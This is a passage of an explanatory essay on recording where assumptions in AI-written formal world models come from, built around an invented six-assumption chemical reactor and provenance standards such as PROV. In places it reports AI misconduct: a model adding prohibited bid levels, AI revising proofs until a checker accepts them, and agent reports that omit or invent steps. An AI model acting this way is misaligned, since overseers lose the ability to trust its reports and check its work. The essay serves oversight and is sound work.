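# Provenance tracing of assumptions in AI-assembled formal world models

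## Assumptions, guarantees and where assumptions come from

A formal world model is a mathematical description of how an environment behaves, precise enough to prove statements about it. Engineers have built such models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars to show in advance that the machines will stay within safe limits. Every formal world model makes assumptions, which are things it takes as given without proof, such as the range of a parameter, a physical law, a claim that two failures are independent, or a decision about what to leave out. A proof about the model is only as reliable as these assumptions, and AI systems now write many of them, often without naming a source. Provenance tracing means recording where each assumption came from, so that anyone relying on the proof can tell a measurement from a guess.

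In AI research, "world model" can also mean a representation that a system learns and uses to predict what will happen next. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that these learned models often leave operational assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints outside the model, while safety assurance needs them to be explicit. A formal world model must include them explicitly because a proof can use only what has been stated.

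### What a safety proof establishes

One prominent plan for making AI safe, called "guaranteed safe AI", depends on such models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that a powerful system should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks whether the system meets the specification, and it produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

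Their appendix gives the formal version. A policy $\pi$ maps the system's past observations and actions to a distribution over its next actions. A world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. Returning a set instead of a single distribution lets the model leave the probabilities open where nobody knows them. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the pair $(\pi, m)$, and the verifier computes or estimates that number.

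Both functions take $\pi$ and $m$ as arguments, but not the world, so whatever the verifier establishes has the form "if the assumptions in $m$ hold, the property holds". *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) makes the same point about Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof: "What the kernel certifies is a conditional." The kernel checks the derivation but not whether the premises are justified, so a theorem that assumes more than its source does can still pass.

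Dalrymple and colleagues know this and offer some remedies. The model should be conservative where possible, bounding quantities it cannot predict exactly, because a bound can be correct without being exact. An assessor, the person or body that decides whether to rely on the verifier's result, can also discount the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a property proved for those steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon$ of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%. But somebody has to supply $\epsilon$, and they cannot estimate it from a bare proof.

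Some critics think the world is too complicated to model formally. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the real world, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. That seems right, but code can state an assumption explicitly without showing who chose it or why.

### A reactor with six assumptions

In an invented example, a chemical reactor must stay below 95 °C. The reaction gives off heat, and a jacket of coolant around the vessel carries it away. In an emergency, operators can also quench the reaction by flooding the vessel with cold water. The formal model of the reactor has six assumptions.

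| Label | Assumption | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | The heat-transfer coefficient: how readily heat passes from the vessel to the jacket | Plant data |
| L1 | The heat-release law: how fast the reaction produces heat | A cited paper |
| H1 | The maximum feed rate | An engineer set it |
| M1 | The coolant valve opens within 3 seconds | An AI, without a source |
| M2 | Quench water is never above 25 °C | An AI, without a source |
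| M3 | Pump and valve failures are independent | An AI, without a source |

There are two ways to prove that the temperature $T$ stays below the limit. In the jacket-cooling proof, L1 and H1 cap the rate at which heat appears, M1 limits how long it builds up before coolant flows, and D1 gives the rate at which the jacket removes it. The emergency-quench proof uses L1 and H1 again, with M2 fixing how much heat each litre of water can absorb:

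$$D1 \wedge L1 \wedge H1 \wedge M1 \Rightarrow T < 95\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

$$L1 \wedge H1 \wedge M2 \Rightarrow T < 95\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

A real model would need far more, such as the volume of quench water, but we treat all of that as settled here. The assumptions on the left of each arrow form a support set, which is a set sufficient for the conclusion. Both sets are minimal, since each proof fails if any member is removed.

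A casual reader would miss some of the dependencies even in this small model. Each proof depends on an assumption the AI made up, the jacket proof on M1 and the quench proof on M2, so if only one of these assumptions is false, one proof still stands. Both proofs also depend on L1 and H1, so an error in either breaks both, even though these assumptions come from more reputable sources.

Neither proof uses M3, so it is easy to overlook. It would matter if someone later asked how often the pump and the valve fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the usual calculation for redundant components: if two components each fail at a rate of at most $1/n$, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most $1/n^2$, or one in a million when $n = 1{,}000$. If the pump and the valve share a power supply, the true rate could be as high as one in a thousand.

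### Models that an AI writes

Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to help with the modelling. One of their routes to a world model is to have language models write it as a program, and they grade the result partly by how thoroughly people audit it. Level 3 on their scale from 0 to 5 requires a full audit by human domain experts. One attraction of programs is that people can read them. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, a 2026 paper on world models in this form, points out that one can check the coherence of a readable program directly but has to infer that of a neural network.

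In *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 34 peer-reviewed papers published between 2022 and April 2026 on using language models for formal modeling. In a typical pipeline, a person describes a system in ordinary language and a language model turns the description into a formal model. A model checker, which explores every state the system can reach, then looks for violations of the required property. Any counterexample goes back to the language model so that it can repair the formal model. Sixteen of the papers report strong or promising results and five report weak ones. A recurring finding is that language models handle syntax well but meaning badly. Several of the studies checked only whether the formal model compiled or parsed. Newcomb and Ochoa warn that a model that parses but misdescribes its system gives unsound results and may give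 developers false confidence.

The review is poor evidence about what current systems can do, as Newcomb and Ochoa acknowledge. Most of the papers it covers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the newest model in any of them was GPT-5. Later work suggests that language models now make few syntax errors in simple cases but still often fail to capture the intended rules. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to formalize nine simple games with known rules. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the researchers' reference model. The language models mostly erred by adding things. In one game with two permitted bids, Claude Opus 5 added further bid levels, which the instructions explicitly prohibited, and its formal model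 grew to 101 states.

The 106 models are not necessarily all wrong, because the comparison penalizes harmless differences in granularity and some games admit several reasonable formalizations. The researchers had also switched off the language models' reasoning. The invented bids are still a clear example of what M1, M2 and M3 stand for: content that the task did not supply and no source supports, in a model that passes its checks. Djaffal and colleagues note that safety quantities, such as which states are reachable, come from the model rather than the situation, so invented content like this changes the quantities themselves. They did not measure how much this harms later planning.

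Language models also seldom state the assumptions their work needs. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, a 2026 study of risk prediction in child welfare, health care and employment, examined responses whose method was valid only under certain statistical assumptions. In an initial set of models, 2.4% of those responses included even one such assumption. Among frontier models the figure was 21.1%, but it varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 included one in 29 of its 30 child-welfare responses.

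A proof in a formal language must state every assumption it uses. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) describes a system built on this requirement. An AI agent proposes a model and its assumptions, a scientist approves or rejects them, and Lean checks everything that follows. On four small problems, such as predicting how a cup of coffee cools, the scientist had to read at most 97 lines and typically about 30, while the full proofs ran to as many as 428. The scientist reads less, but the model's correctness now depends entirely on the review of those few lines.

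The UK's research funding agency ARIA has drawn the same conclusion on a larger scale. In May 2026 its programme director Nora Ammann published a second version of the thesis behind its Safeguarded AI programme, which pays for tools that let many AI agents produce formally verified work. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The reasoning is that once machines can find and check proofs easily, people no longer need to read the proofs, but they still need to read whatever the checker accepts without proof. ARIA's planned database would guarantee that every stored theorem is true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms", and M1 could be one of those axioms.

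One capability Ammann wants is "making the provenance of specific choices and changes inspectable". The thesis also raises the question of how one organization can use another's proof, as when a regulator accepts a manufacturer's safety case. Assumptions with no recorded source cause the most trouble in such cases, because the regulator took no part in choosing them. The thesis is a funder's statement of aims for a programme that runs until the end of 2027, so it is evidence of demand for such tools, not evidence that they work.

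### Origin, support and truth

An assumption's origin class is the kind of source it came from. Most assumptions fall into one of four classes: an empirical dataset, the cited literature, a human author, or AI generation. The reactor has at least one of each, and real models also mix them, sometimes within a single number. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, a 2026 paper on documenting simulations, includes a customer service model whose probabilities, according to ChatGPT's summary, came partly from company data and partly from informed guesses.

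Assumptions in the classes other than AI generation may also lack a written source. When Coretto formalized five classical results in statistics and traced their 32 mathematical conditions to the cited sources, he found that the sources stated 22 and relied on 9 without stating them. The remaining one was a gap in the argument, for which a repair already existed. He chose the five results to illustrate how this happens, so the proportions are weak evidence about statistics in general. People also add assumptions. In a case from *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, engineers formalizing an aircraft monitor added by hand the uncontroversial assumption that the aircraft weighs more than zero, which the requirements document never mentions.

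A machine-supplied assumption is one whose content an AI chose, whether or not a person later approved it. The assumptions that come from the agent in Medvedev and colleagues' system therefore stay machine-supplied after the scientist accepts them. Approval doesn't change their status because approving an assumption is different from validating it, which means checking it against evidence independent of whoever or whatever proposed it. An engineer who reads M1 and finds 3 seconds plausible has approved it, but would have to go to the plant and time the valve to validate it.

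Ignoring that difference leads to what might be called error laundering, in which an unvalidated claim gains authority by passing through a formal, cited or human-approved step that did not test it. Suppose the AI writes "3 seconds" for a valve that nobody has timed. Every later step can be in order and still leave that number untested. The verifier accepts the jacket proof, the safety report describes the reactor as formally verified, and a manager signs the report. A year later, another team copies the 3 seconds into its own model and cites the report.

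*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, a 2026 paper on checking AI-produced research, distinguishes the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool runs, and the verdict the tool returns. A sound tool guarantees that the verdict is correct for the artefact, but no tool guarantees that the artefact matches the claim. If acceptance by Lean is the only measure of success, an AI will keep revising its translation until Lean accepts it, and will be rewarded as much for replacing the author's argument as for translating it.

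Where an assumption came from, whether its source supports it, and whether it is true are separate questions. For L1, the record names a paper as the source. To find out whether the paper supports L1, someone has to read it and check whether the law covers the temperatures and concentrations in this reactor. Even if it does, the paper's measurements could be wrong, and finding out requires further evidence about the reaction.

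Whether an assumption has support and whether it is true are separate questions. M1 has no source to support it, yet the valve may open in two seconds every time. D1 might come from a real dataset, correctly analysed, and be false today because scale has built up on the jacket since the measurements. With an origin record, a reader can answer the first question directly and the second by opening the source it identifies. For the third, the record is at most evidence, and someone would have to measure how strong that evidence is.

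### What the record is for

Records of origin are useful only if they let an assessor do something that the proof alone does not. The assessor could use them to weight assumptions, placing less confidence in conclusions that rest on assumptions with weaker origins. They could also use them to decide which assumptions to audit, since expert time is limited. Or they could quarantine an unvalidated assumption, so that people can still use it but cannot treat its consequences as established. If M1 and M2 were quarantined, engineers could still explore both reactor proofs, but the assessor could not yet call the reactor safe on the basis of either.

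The methods come from fields that developed separately. Data managers have standards for provenance records, which describe what a thing derives from, what process produced it and who was involved. Software engineers link requirements to code and tests. Proof assistants can list the axioms a theorem depends on, called its axiom footprint. Since the 1970s, AI researchers have built systems that track which beliefs rest on which assumptions.

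We found no published system that combines all of these for a formal world model. The closest is EG-VAR, which was built for questions about tables of data (Ren 2026, *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*). When a language model needs a value, a tool reads it from the table, and only the software running the tool can enter that value into the proof as an axiom. An audited list of mappings connects facts about cells to facts about the world. Lean checks the derivation, and a separate script can confirm that every axiom the proof depends on is of a permitted kind. Evidence also has a grade (verified, supported, plausible or speculative) that can fall but never rise, so a conclusion's grade is never higher than that of its weakest premise. Claims that the language model proposes from its own heuristics can enter only at the two lowest grades. Under that rule, M1 and the jacket proof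 would both be graded plausible at best.

With formal goals prepared in advance, EG-VAR answered 120 of 120 questions correctly, against 114 for the same language model with the same tools. When language models had to write the formal goals themselves, Claude Sonnet misformalized 3.3% of the questions and Claude Opus 1.7%. Ren tested only single tables, which are much simpler than a reactor. He concedes that a wrong mapping can certify a wrong claim even after an audit, so error laundering remains possible at the step people are supposed to have checked.

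Other systems combine some of these pieces. *SWE-Proof*, a 2026 project on proving software repairs correct, maps each axiom about existing code to its evidence and runs the real code to test whether the axiom holds. No such test refuted an axiom in the set it admitted. This comes closer than EG-VAR to checking whether an assumption is true, but it relies on being able to run a software function at will, which can't be done with an emergency quench. In theoretical physics, *Solver Agent* (2026) keeps a ledger with separate entry types for assumptions and literature lookups, and a reader can use it to trace any conclusion backwards.

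Two systems for formalizing mathematics focus on the link to the source. *Fyan* (2026) stores the file and page range behind every statement, and ordinary code inserts these details so that the language model cannot invent them. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) requires a verbatim quotation and a page citation for its reference entries. If the system can neither remove an assumption nor match it to the source, it asks the user for explicit approval.

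Most of this work is only months old, and a fuller combination may already exist. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), a paper on provenance in AI agent workflows, cites the early assumption-tracking systems, the algebra of database provenance and the PROV standard for provenance records.

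## What a provenance record contains

PROV is a widely used general standard for describing where things come from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published it in 2013 so that different systems could exchange provenance records. It can describe anything from a file to an idea, and it can record much of what an assessor would want to know about an assumption's history.

### Entities, activities and agents

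W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a data model that describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is something that has a history or plays a part in one, such as a dataset, a paper or an assumption. An activity, such as copying an equation out of a paper, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organization or a piece of running software.

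Suppose an engineer copied L1, the reactor's heat-release law, from the cited paper. In PROV's terms, the copying `used` the paper, and L1 `wasGeneratedBy` the copying. These statements link the paper and L1 to the same activity but do not establish that L1 came from the paper. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it. The activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. PROV therefore has a separate relation, `wasDerivedFrom`, but does not specify when it holds, so whoever writes the record has to decide.

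Other relations deal with responsibility. `wasAttributedTo` links L1 to the engineer. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains this relation as shorthand for saying that the engineer was responsible for the activity that generated L1. Attribution is useful when nobody knows what that activity was. `actedOnBehalfOf` records delegation, as when an engineer works for a company or an AI works for an engineer. Whoever delegates keeps some responsibility for the result.

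The table below gives records for L1 and M1 in PROV's notation, with simplified names. The "brief" is the reactor description that the AI received. It mentions a coolant valve but gives no opening time.

| | L1: heat-release law | M1: valve opens within 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the activity | `used(copying, paper)` | `used(drafting, brief)` |
| Output of the activity | `wasGeneratedBy(L1, copying)` | `wasGeneratedBy(M1, drafting)` |
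| Source of the content | `wasDerivedFrom(L1, paper)` | (no statement) |
| Responsible agent | `wasAttributedTo(L1, engineer)` | `wasAttributedTo(M1, AI)` |
| Delegation | `actedOnBehalfOf(engineer, company)` | `actedOnBehalfOf(AI, engineer)` |

The two records look much alike, but the most important difference is that M1 has no derivation. The AI used the brief, but the 3 seconds did not come from it, just as the painting did not come from the unused paint. If someone added `wasDerivedFrom(M1, brief)` by mistake, the record would still follow PROV's rules.

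The gap is also ambiguous, because it could mean that M1 has no source or that nobody recorded one. PROV lets applications add their own attributes, so a record for a formal world model should state the origin class explicitly. A reader cannot work it out from the agent's type, because PROV classes all running software as software agents, including both a script that calculates D1 from plant data and an AI that makes up M1. Attribution doesn't show the origin class either, because it records responsibility, and the person responsible for an assumption may not have chosen its content. The engineer who asked the AI for a model bears some responsibility for M1, and a record that attributed M1 to the engineer alone would be valid in PROV.

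### What AI agents add

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan tasks and use tools. In this scheme, an AI agent is a special type of PROV agent, and each use of a tool or call to a language model is an activity. A call uses a prompt and a model, and generates a response. The entry for the model includes its name, its provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how much its responses vary. The scheme attributes both the response and any decision based on it to the agent. Programmers add a short marker to each tool's code and a wrapper around the language model, and the software then records this information automatically.

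Souza and colleagues' use case is a metal 3D printer. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several control settings, and GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad decision can affect many later layers. A user can trace a bad decision back to the prompt, the response and the sensor data, or forward to whatever it affected. They illustrated this with five queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live data connection was still under development. They did not measure whether the records help people find errors.

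A record like this would be good evidence about M1. If the opening time appears in the response but not in the prompt or the output of any tool, the AI probably supplied it. But a simple text search could mislead, because the AI could have calculated the time from its input. For example, the brief might say that the valve travels 60 mm at 20 mm per second, which gives 3 seconds.

Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, a review published in September, argues that records of AI decisions need more than this. Knowing that one task followed another does not explain why the system chose it over the alternatives. Alnasir would have the record include:

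- the model's identity and version
- the exact input, and how the system had preprocessed it
- the settings used to run the model
- the model's confidence or uncertainty
- the rule that turned the model's output into a decision
- the action that followed.

The decision rule matters a great deal for M1 because the AI might have picked 3 seconds as either the typical opening time for such a valve or the longest plausible one. The jacket-cooling proof needs the longest time, so a typical value would make the proof unsafe. A prompt and a response may not show which the AI intended.

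Alnasir points out that PROV-AGENT is mainly for language models and similar systems, and many other learned models have no prompts. If a machine-learning model had estimated D1 from plant data, the record would need to identify the trained version of that model and any readings discarded beforehand. Records must also distinguish plans from actions, because an AI may plan to look up the valve's datasheet and never do it. Some basic questions remain open, such as whether a retrained model counts as a new component or the same component in a new state. Alnasir derived these requirements from the literature and did not test whether records that meet them lead to better decisions.

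### Nanopublications and RO-Crates

Someone has to store these records and pass them on. Two formats for doing so differ mainly in how much goes into one package.

A nanopublication contains a single claim in machine-readable form. It has three parts, according to the documentation for the nanopub software library. The assertion is the claim itself. The provenance describes how the claim came about, for instance through a certain kind of study. The publication information covers the nanopublication as a whole, including who created it, when, and under what licence.

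This separation suits machine-supplied assumptions. If an engineer publishes M1, the engineer's name belongs in the publication information and the AI's in the provenance, so readers can tell the publisher from the source. Several nanopublications can also make the same assertion with different provenance. If a technician later timed the valve and found that it always opened within 3 seconds, a second nanopublication could make the same claim, this time with the measurements as evidence.

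Nanopublications add overhead because even the smallest claim needs its own provenance and publication details. They also do not capture the whole path from evidence to conclusion, so *Traxia* (2026), a proposal for a system in which AI agents publish research, adds an ordered list of reasoning steps.

An RO-Crate (Research Object Crate) packages files with a description of them. *The Agentic Automation Canvas* (Lobentanzer, 2026) uses the format for plans of AI projects. Each of its crates is a ZIP archive containing a machine-readable metadata file, a preview for human readers, the plan and documentation. A related format, Workflow Run RO-Crate, packages the provenance of a computation with its inputs, outputs and code, and Alnasir notes that several workflow systems already support it. A crate for the reactor could hold the model, the plant data behind D1, the AI's prompts and responses,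 and both proofs, so an assessor would not have to request this evidence.

Crates can make plans look like completed actions. Lobentanzer represents the stages of a project's governance as PROV activities, but the crate may predate the project, so some of these activities may never happen. PROV's relations have past-tense names because they describe what has already happened. A reader who wants to know whether someone reviewed M1 should check whether the recorded review took place or was only planned.

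### How fine the record should be

PROV leaves the level of detail to each application. A record can describe a whole file, one equation, one parameter or a single bound on a parameter, and the level of detail determines what a reader can learn from it.

| Level | Example from the reactor | Cost | What a reader may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | The whole model | One record | Which of the six assumptions the AI supplied |
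| Equation | L1 | One record per equation | Constants or limits that come from a different source |
| Parameter | One constant in L1 | One record per number | Different sources for the two ends of its range |
| Bound | The 3 seconds in M1 | Up to two records per number | Assumptions without numbers, such as M3 |

In practice, file-level records can fail to show where individual numbers came from. In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, Penkov and Shen (2026) audited the digital notebook of a materials laboratory. The notebook reliably linked each sample to its measurement files, but it did not link manually entered numbers to any file. The audit compared 26 of these numbers, from six studies, with what the laboratory's software extracted from the files attached to each number's study. Thirteen matched, four differed, and the software extracted no corresponding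 quantity for the other nine.

The discrepancies were hard to explain afterwards. In one study, someone had entered a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but when Penkov and Shen ran the software on the stored file, it returned 8.97. The file or the software might have changed, or the person might have selected different measurements from the same file. Nothing in the database showed which of these had happened. None of the five other platforms that Penkov and Shen examined connects an individual number to both its source file and the version of the software that extracted it, so the laboratory isn't unusually careless.

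The redesigned notebook attaches a source record to every value. For a number extracted from a file, the record lists the file, the software and its version, and the name of the quantity. An automatic check can then repeat the extraction and report any change. Some numbers depend on human choices. To measure the thickness of a coating, for example, a user marks two rectangles on a height map, and different placements gave results from 230 to 770 nanometres. The notebook therefore saves the rectangles too.

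For a calculated number, the notebook stores the formula, its version and the inputs. One example is the wear rate of a coating:

$$K = \frac{A}{2FN}$$

Here $A$ is the cross-sectional area of the worn track, $F$ is the force on it and $N$ is the number of back-and-forth cycles. If a person typed in any of these inputs, or if the source of any of them is unknown, the notebook marks the result as one that nobody can fully recalculate from the raw files. D1 would need a similar record, because engineers calculate a heat-transfer coefficient from temperatures, flow rates and the area of the jacket instead of measuring it directly.

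Penkov and Shen tested the new design with AI agents, which recorded 46 values in two studies. Repeating every extraction and calculation changed none of the values. A separate script that worked directly from the raw files reproduced 44 of them closely and the other two to within about 10%. This was a small test of the researchers' own system, and they had instructed the agents never to type in a number themselves. Still, it shows that records for individual values are feasible, at least when the values come from files that software can read. M1 comes from no file, so such a notebook could at best mark its source as unknown or manual.

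Detailed records take the most time when people have to write them. In the laboratory's notebook, AI agents typically made successive entries one or two seconds apart, while people took between 9 and 23 seconds. An AI that writes a formal world model could therefore attach a record to every bound in little extra time, though people may not have time to read them all.

Recording each number separately also has a drawback. Chemists often fit two constants of a heat-release law to the same measurements, so an error in one partly compensates for an error in the other. If someone takes the two constants from different papers, each has a respectable source, but the law may be wrong. Only a record for the whole equation would show that nobody ever tested the pair together. M3 also needs a record, although it contains no number. Both cases suggest attaching records to assumptions first, and to the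 numbers inside them where those numbers have different origins.

### Assumptions with several authors

Suppose L1 had a more complicated history. The AI takes the law from a paper whose measurements run from 42 °C to 93 °C. An engineer then raises one coefficient by 8% because the plant uses a different catalyst. Later, while tidying up the model, the AI rounds the law's range of validity to 40–95 °C.

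No single origin class describes this accurately. If the record gives the origin as "cited literature", a reader will assume that the paper's measurements extend to 95 °C, when they stop two degrees short. "Human author" would credit the engineer with an equation and a range that the engineer did not choose. "AI generation" would put a published law in the same class as M1, and an assessor might waste time checking the wrong part of it. The rounding matters because a proof that the reactor stays below 95 °C relies on the law right up to that limit, and the paper has no measurements for the last two degrees, where the reactor is closest to danger.

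PROV handles this case by treating each revised version as a new entity with its own activity and agent.

| Version | Activity | Agent | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected the equation, coefficients and range | AI | The paper |
| 2 | Raised one coefficient by 8% | Engineer | Version 1 |
| 3 | Rounded the range to 40–95 °C | AI | Version 2 |

An assessor can compare successive versions to see that a machine supplied the upper limit, while the form of the equation still comes from the paper. If the activity that produced version 2 used no data about the catalyst, the engineer's 8% has no more recorded support than M1 does.

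Many systems keep only one label for each value. In Penkov and Shen's notebook, every value has one of four source kinds: extracted from a file, derived by a formula, manual or unknown. When someone edits an extracted value, its label changes to manual. The notebook still records the original software but overwrites the original number, so the record looks much the same whether someone corrected the final digit or invented a new value.

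Numerical scores have a similar problem. Every Cure's *Epistemic Robustness* page gives an average score of 0.38 for human involvement in creating links, across 68 million links in a large medical knowledge graph, where higher values mean more involvement. This kind of average may describe a whole graph fairly, but an assessor could not tell from an intermediate score which part of a single assumption, such as the revised L1, to check.

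### Who writes the record

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, recommends labelling every connection in a provenance record by its origin. A connection is "instrumented" if the software running the agent recorded it, "inferred" if a person or a model added it afterwards, and "declared" if the agent asserted it. Software can log the order of events, but deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgment.

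M1's record could contain both kinds of information. Software can log that the AI opened no valve datasheet before writing the assumption. If the AI adds that 3 seconds is typical for valves of this type, readers should treat that as the AI's own statement, not as a source.

Agents' own reports leave out most of what they do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs for 5,115 sessions in which agents worked for software developers. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its session. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A report can omit actions and still be accurate, and reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's work. But if a report omits the step where the AI made up a number, that single omission can make it inadequate as a provenance record.

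Agents can report their sources accurately. Before the notebook had fields for sources, the agents in Penkov and Shen's laboratory named the source file for every result in ordinary text, and the few results that the researchers checked all matched. But software could not search or check this text. Once the notebook had those fields, the automatic check could test an agent's statements about sources.

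Explanations are harder to test than file names. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a structured record in which an agent describes its own reasoning. The paper acknowledges that the agent may make up a coherent story after the fact or write something plausible but empty. It argues that such records are still worth having, as doctors' case notes are, and that people can compare them with what the agent did. For example, if an agent reports that it ruled out a network fault, the log should contain the relevant checks. This comparison would work for M1 if the AI reported consulting a datasheet, but not if it reported relying on general knowledge.

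Software capture can also miss things. PROV-AGENT records events from inside the agent's program, so it can miss a tool that nobody has instrumented. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an AI research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, takes recording "out of the agent's hands entirely" by monitoring files. It labels a connection as inferred when another step could explain the same change, and as observed otherwise. But monitoring files would not show why the AI chose 3 seconds, because that choice took place inside the language model. All logs also need protection against later alteration.

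### Complete records and true assumptions

Suppose M1's record is complete, with the prompt, response, model version and origin class all captured by software. PROV has rules for checking such a record. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) explains that a "valid" record describes a consistent history, a sense of validity closer to logical consistency. A checker could reject a record in which a proof used M1 before the AI had generated it, but it could not detect that the valve really takes five seconds.

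Two people can give conflicting accounts of the same thing in PROV, and both are valid. According to the documentation of prov, a software library for the standard, PROV captures someone's account of what happened, "not an absolute truth". W3C partly addresses such conflicts with bundles, named sets of provenance statements that can have provenance of their own. An assessor can use them to find out who wrote each account and when, which may give a reason to trust one more than the other.

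In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that PROV records and agents' logs show what a system ran but not why a claim is correct or which evidence supports it. They want every important claim linked to the evidence for and against it. This would help with L1, where there is a paper to read, but not with M1, where there is nothing to link to.

Repeating a calculation doesn't show that its result is correct either. If one of the plant's thermometers reads two degrees low, D1 will be wrong, and Penkov and Shen's automatic check would reproduce the same wrong value every time. The record would list a fresh test, such as timing the coolant valve, as a new activity with the measurements as its output.

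## Linking each part of a model to a requirement or source

A provenance record covers the history of one assumption. An assessor usually also has questions about the whole model, such as whether every part has a source, or which safety claims to recheck after someone corrects a dataset. Software engineers have dealt with similar questions for decades, because a large program may have to meet thousands of requirements (statements of what it must do). They use a practice called requirements traceability, in which they record typed connections, called trace links, between a requirement, the people or documents it came from, the code that implements it, and the tests that check it.

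### Before and after the specification

*An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) gives the usual definition of traceability. It is the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards, from its origins to the product in use, and backwards.

They divide a requirement's life at the requirements specification, the document that lists what the product must do. Before that point, a requirement may be a remark in a meeting or a line in a memo, and several such statements may merge into one sentence in the specification. Afterwards, designers, programmers and testers use that sentence to build the product. People can trace in either direction on either side of the specification, which gives the four types of link that Jarke (1998) distinguishes. In the table below, the formal world model takes the place of the specification.

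| | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The paper behind L1 has a correction. Which assumptions came from it? | Who set the maximum feed rate in H1, and why? |
| After the model | Which proofs use M1? | Which assumptions does the jacket-cooling proof use? |

Gotel and Finkelstein spent a year studying how this worked in practice. They studied more than 100 practitioners through focus groups, questionnaires and project observation, and reviewed more than 100 tools. The tools mostly handled links after the specification, but most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from missing links before it. The most common complaint was that people could not find or reach the source of a requirement. The study relies heavily on what practitioners reported, and the pattern may have changed in the more than thirty years since.

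Formal methods solve only part of this problem. Software that derives a program automatically from a specification can also keep the links between the two and repeat the derivation after a change. Gotel and Finkelstein expected that linking the specification back to its own sources would remain a problem even then. Formal world models have the same problem, because a proof assistant can list the assumptions a proof uses but can't determine why people chose them.

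When written records were inadequate, the practitioners in the study looked for the people involved and talked to them. An assessor can do this for H1 by phoning the engineer. For M1, the assessor could ask the AI, but a new session may not have access to the original one, so the answer could be made up. Records made at the time therefore matter more for machine-supplied assumptions than for human ones.

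### A matrix for the reactor

A traceability matrix is a table that shows which items in one list have links to items in another. Suppose the reactor has three safety requirements:

- R1: jacket cooling keeps the temperature below 95 °C.
- R2: the emergency quench keeps the temperature below 95 °C.
- R3: an alarm sounds before the temperature reaches 90 °C.

The matrix below links each assumption to its source and to the requirements it supports. The crosses under R1 and R2 are based on the two proofs.

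| Assumption | Source | R1: jacket | R2: quench | R3: alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: heat-transfer coefficient | Plant dataset | × | | |
| L1: heat-release law | Cited paper | × | × | |
| H1: maximum feed rate | Engineer | × | × | |
| M1: valve opens within 3 seconds | | × | | |
| M2: quench water never above 25 °C | | | × | |
| M3: independent failures | | | | |

M1, M2 and M3 have empty cells in the source column, which means they have no source. An empty requirement column means the model does not cover that requirement. R3's column is empty because nothing in this model describes the alarm. The verifier could complete both temperature proofs without anyone noticing that the alarm remains unchecked.

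The matrix also shows what to recheck when a source changes. Let $S$ be the set of pairs $(a, s)$ in which assumption $a$ has source $s$, and let $U$ be the set of pairs $(a, r)$ in which requirement $r$ uses assumption $a$. If source $s$ changes, the requirements to recheck are

$$\{\, r : (a,s) \in S \text{ and } (a,r) \in U \text{ for some assumption } a \,\}.$$

If plant staff discover that a thermometer reads two degrees low and correct the data behind D1, engineers have to recheck R1 but not R2. If the paper behind L1 turns out to contain an error, they have to recheck both.

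M1 can never cause this query to return a requirement, because M1 has no source that could change. If the plant replaces the coolant valve with a slower one, R1 will depend on a false number, but nothing in the matrix will show this. A missing source therefore remains a problem even if the assumption was true when the AI wrote it. An engineer could avoid this problem by linking M1 to the valve it describes.

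A link in the matrix does not show that the paper supports L1, and someone has to keep the links up to date. Large projects can have thousands of items, too many to read as a table, so engineers often store the links in a database and query it.

Some evidence suggests that trace links are worth the effort in ordinary software. Mäder and Egyed (2015) had 71 people change source code with and without trace links. With the links, participants worked 24% faster and their solutions were 50% more correct. Rempel and Mäder (2016) examined 24 open-source projects and found fewer defects in components with more complete links, although this may be because careful teams produce both good links and good code. Neither study involved assumptions about the physical world.

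### Parts that trace to nothing

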